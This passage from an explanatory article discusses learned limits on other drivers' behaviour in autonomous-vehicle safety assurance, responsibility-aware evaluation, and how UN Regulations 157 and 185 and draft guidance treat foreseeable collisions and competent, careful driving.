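An obvious objection to learned limits is that a driver can exceed them. In the car-following example, the calculation assumes that at a gap of 5 metres the human will brake at no more than 3 m/s². If the human brakes at 6 m/s², the cars collide 1.25 seconds later, even if the robot car brakes fully at the same instant.

Leung, Veer and colleagues accept that such behaviour invalidates the assurance, and suggest adding a detector for events unlike anything in the training data. The detector would help with a driver who has been weaving for some time, but like the driving-mode classifier, it would recognise sudden hard braking too late.

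They make a better case for using the learned concept to evaluate driving, which they call "responsibility-aware" evaluation. An engineer could go through a recording and look for moments when a driver within the learned limits could have forced a crash. If the robot car put itself in such a position, it took an unreasonable risk, even if no crash followed. If it never did, responded correctly and was still hit, the other driver must have gone outside the limits (assuming that the vehicle model is accurate and the crash came within the two-second horizon). The objection is much weaker here because this use doesn't depend on other drivers obeying the limits.

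However, the concept is a one-sided test of who was responsible, because the calculation requires the robot car alone to satisfy the constraint. That is a sensible precaution when designing a controller, but a questionable way to assign blame between two drivers who could both have braked. Leung, Veer and colleagues leave the division of responsibility to future work. RSS assigns responsibility with explicit rules, which are easier to debate than two constants fitted to simulator data.

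### What regulators count as foreseeable

Leung, Veer and colleagues see a broad desire to codify shared notions of safety. They cite IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 that deals with the assumptions in safety-related models for automated driving.

Regulators have used the idea of foreseeable behaviour for some years. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's steering and speed within its lane. According to the text on Lexploria, a legal research site, the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". In the two-car game, "foreseeable" limits what the human car may do, and "preventable" depends on what the robot car can do. The regulation's table of contents, as reproduced by MarkLines, lists an annex of guidance on critical traffic scenarios. It contains two computational models of a "competent and careful"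 driver, which engineers can use to judge whether a human could have prevented a particular crash.

The next sentence of the regulation requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. It doesn't mention foreseeability, so the system apparently has to avoid such a collision even if the other driver did something bizarre. A car that relies on learned limits in ordinary driving would therefore still need a good response to drivers who break them. It could keep the worst-case table for this, since the table gives the best available avoidance command even when V is negative.

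A British proposal from May 2026 would change the wording slightly. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the proposal would keep the phrase about foreseeable and preventable collisions and add that the system must be free of unreasonable risks to its occupants and other road users.

### The new UN rules on driverless cars

Rules for fully automated driving are much newer. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations voted for two instruments, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls them the first international regulation of their kind.

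Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it should take effect at the end of January 2027. The other instrument works through national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory, including the United States, is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of it into its own rules.

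The drafts rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. This approach probably leaves manufacturers to choose many of their own assumptions about other drivers and defend them to the authorities. What may be assumed could also differ between countries. China's representative told the forum's working party in January that China's national regulation builds on the draft but adds more detailed provisions.

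Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would require an automated system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers would have to explain how they determine that level. The guidance doesn't presume that any one approach is best, but it does call for proper selection and interpretation of data on how people drive. Limits learned from 38 people in a simulator would be hard to justify under that condition, although the same method could be applied to better data.

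Regulators also have to deal with cars that are too cautious, since the draft prohibits unreasonable disruption to traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a British proposal to clarify that normal interactions, such as using an on-ramp, don't count as disruption even when other road users have to adjust their speed. On this reading, an autonomous car may rely on some cooperation from other drivers when it joins a highway, which a strict worst-case controller would not do. A car that repeatedly stopped on the ramp because it assumed the worst of other drivers might break the rule against disruption.

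Two other proposals deal with collisions that the robot car did not cause. The engineering society SAE suggested in May 2026 that manufacturers should analyse the root cause of every collision in their real-world testing, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports. If the automated system played a part, the manufacturer would have to show, before approval, how it had fixed the problem. The other proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, would remove collisions from the examples of failure to meet the requirements, because some are unavoidable, such as when a road user suddenly appears in front of the car. In both cases, a record of V would help an investigator work out whether the car still had an escape when the other driver acted, and whether it had taken an avoidable risk beforehand.

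The discussion is due to continue at a UN working group meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, whose agenda on GlobalAutoRegs includes end-to-end systems and the assessment of competent and careful driving.

### Safety layers from manufacturers

A learned planner's output could be checked against two published sets of rules, Mobileye's RSS and NVIDIA's Safety Force Field. Leung, Veer and colleagues cite both as inspiration for their braking concept, which gave the highest values on US 101. Their version is much simpler than either company's rules. For example, it leaves out the response time in RSS, and including that delay would lower V whenever a car is following another closely. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the companies' rules are too optimistic.

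In Waymo's system, the foundation model that generates the trajectory also produces the signals for checking it, so an error in that model could affect both the trajectory and the check. A rule that uses only measured positions and speeds would not be affected by that error, but it would need explicit limits on what other drivers are assumed to do.
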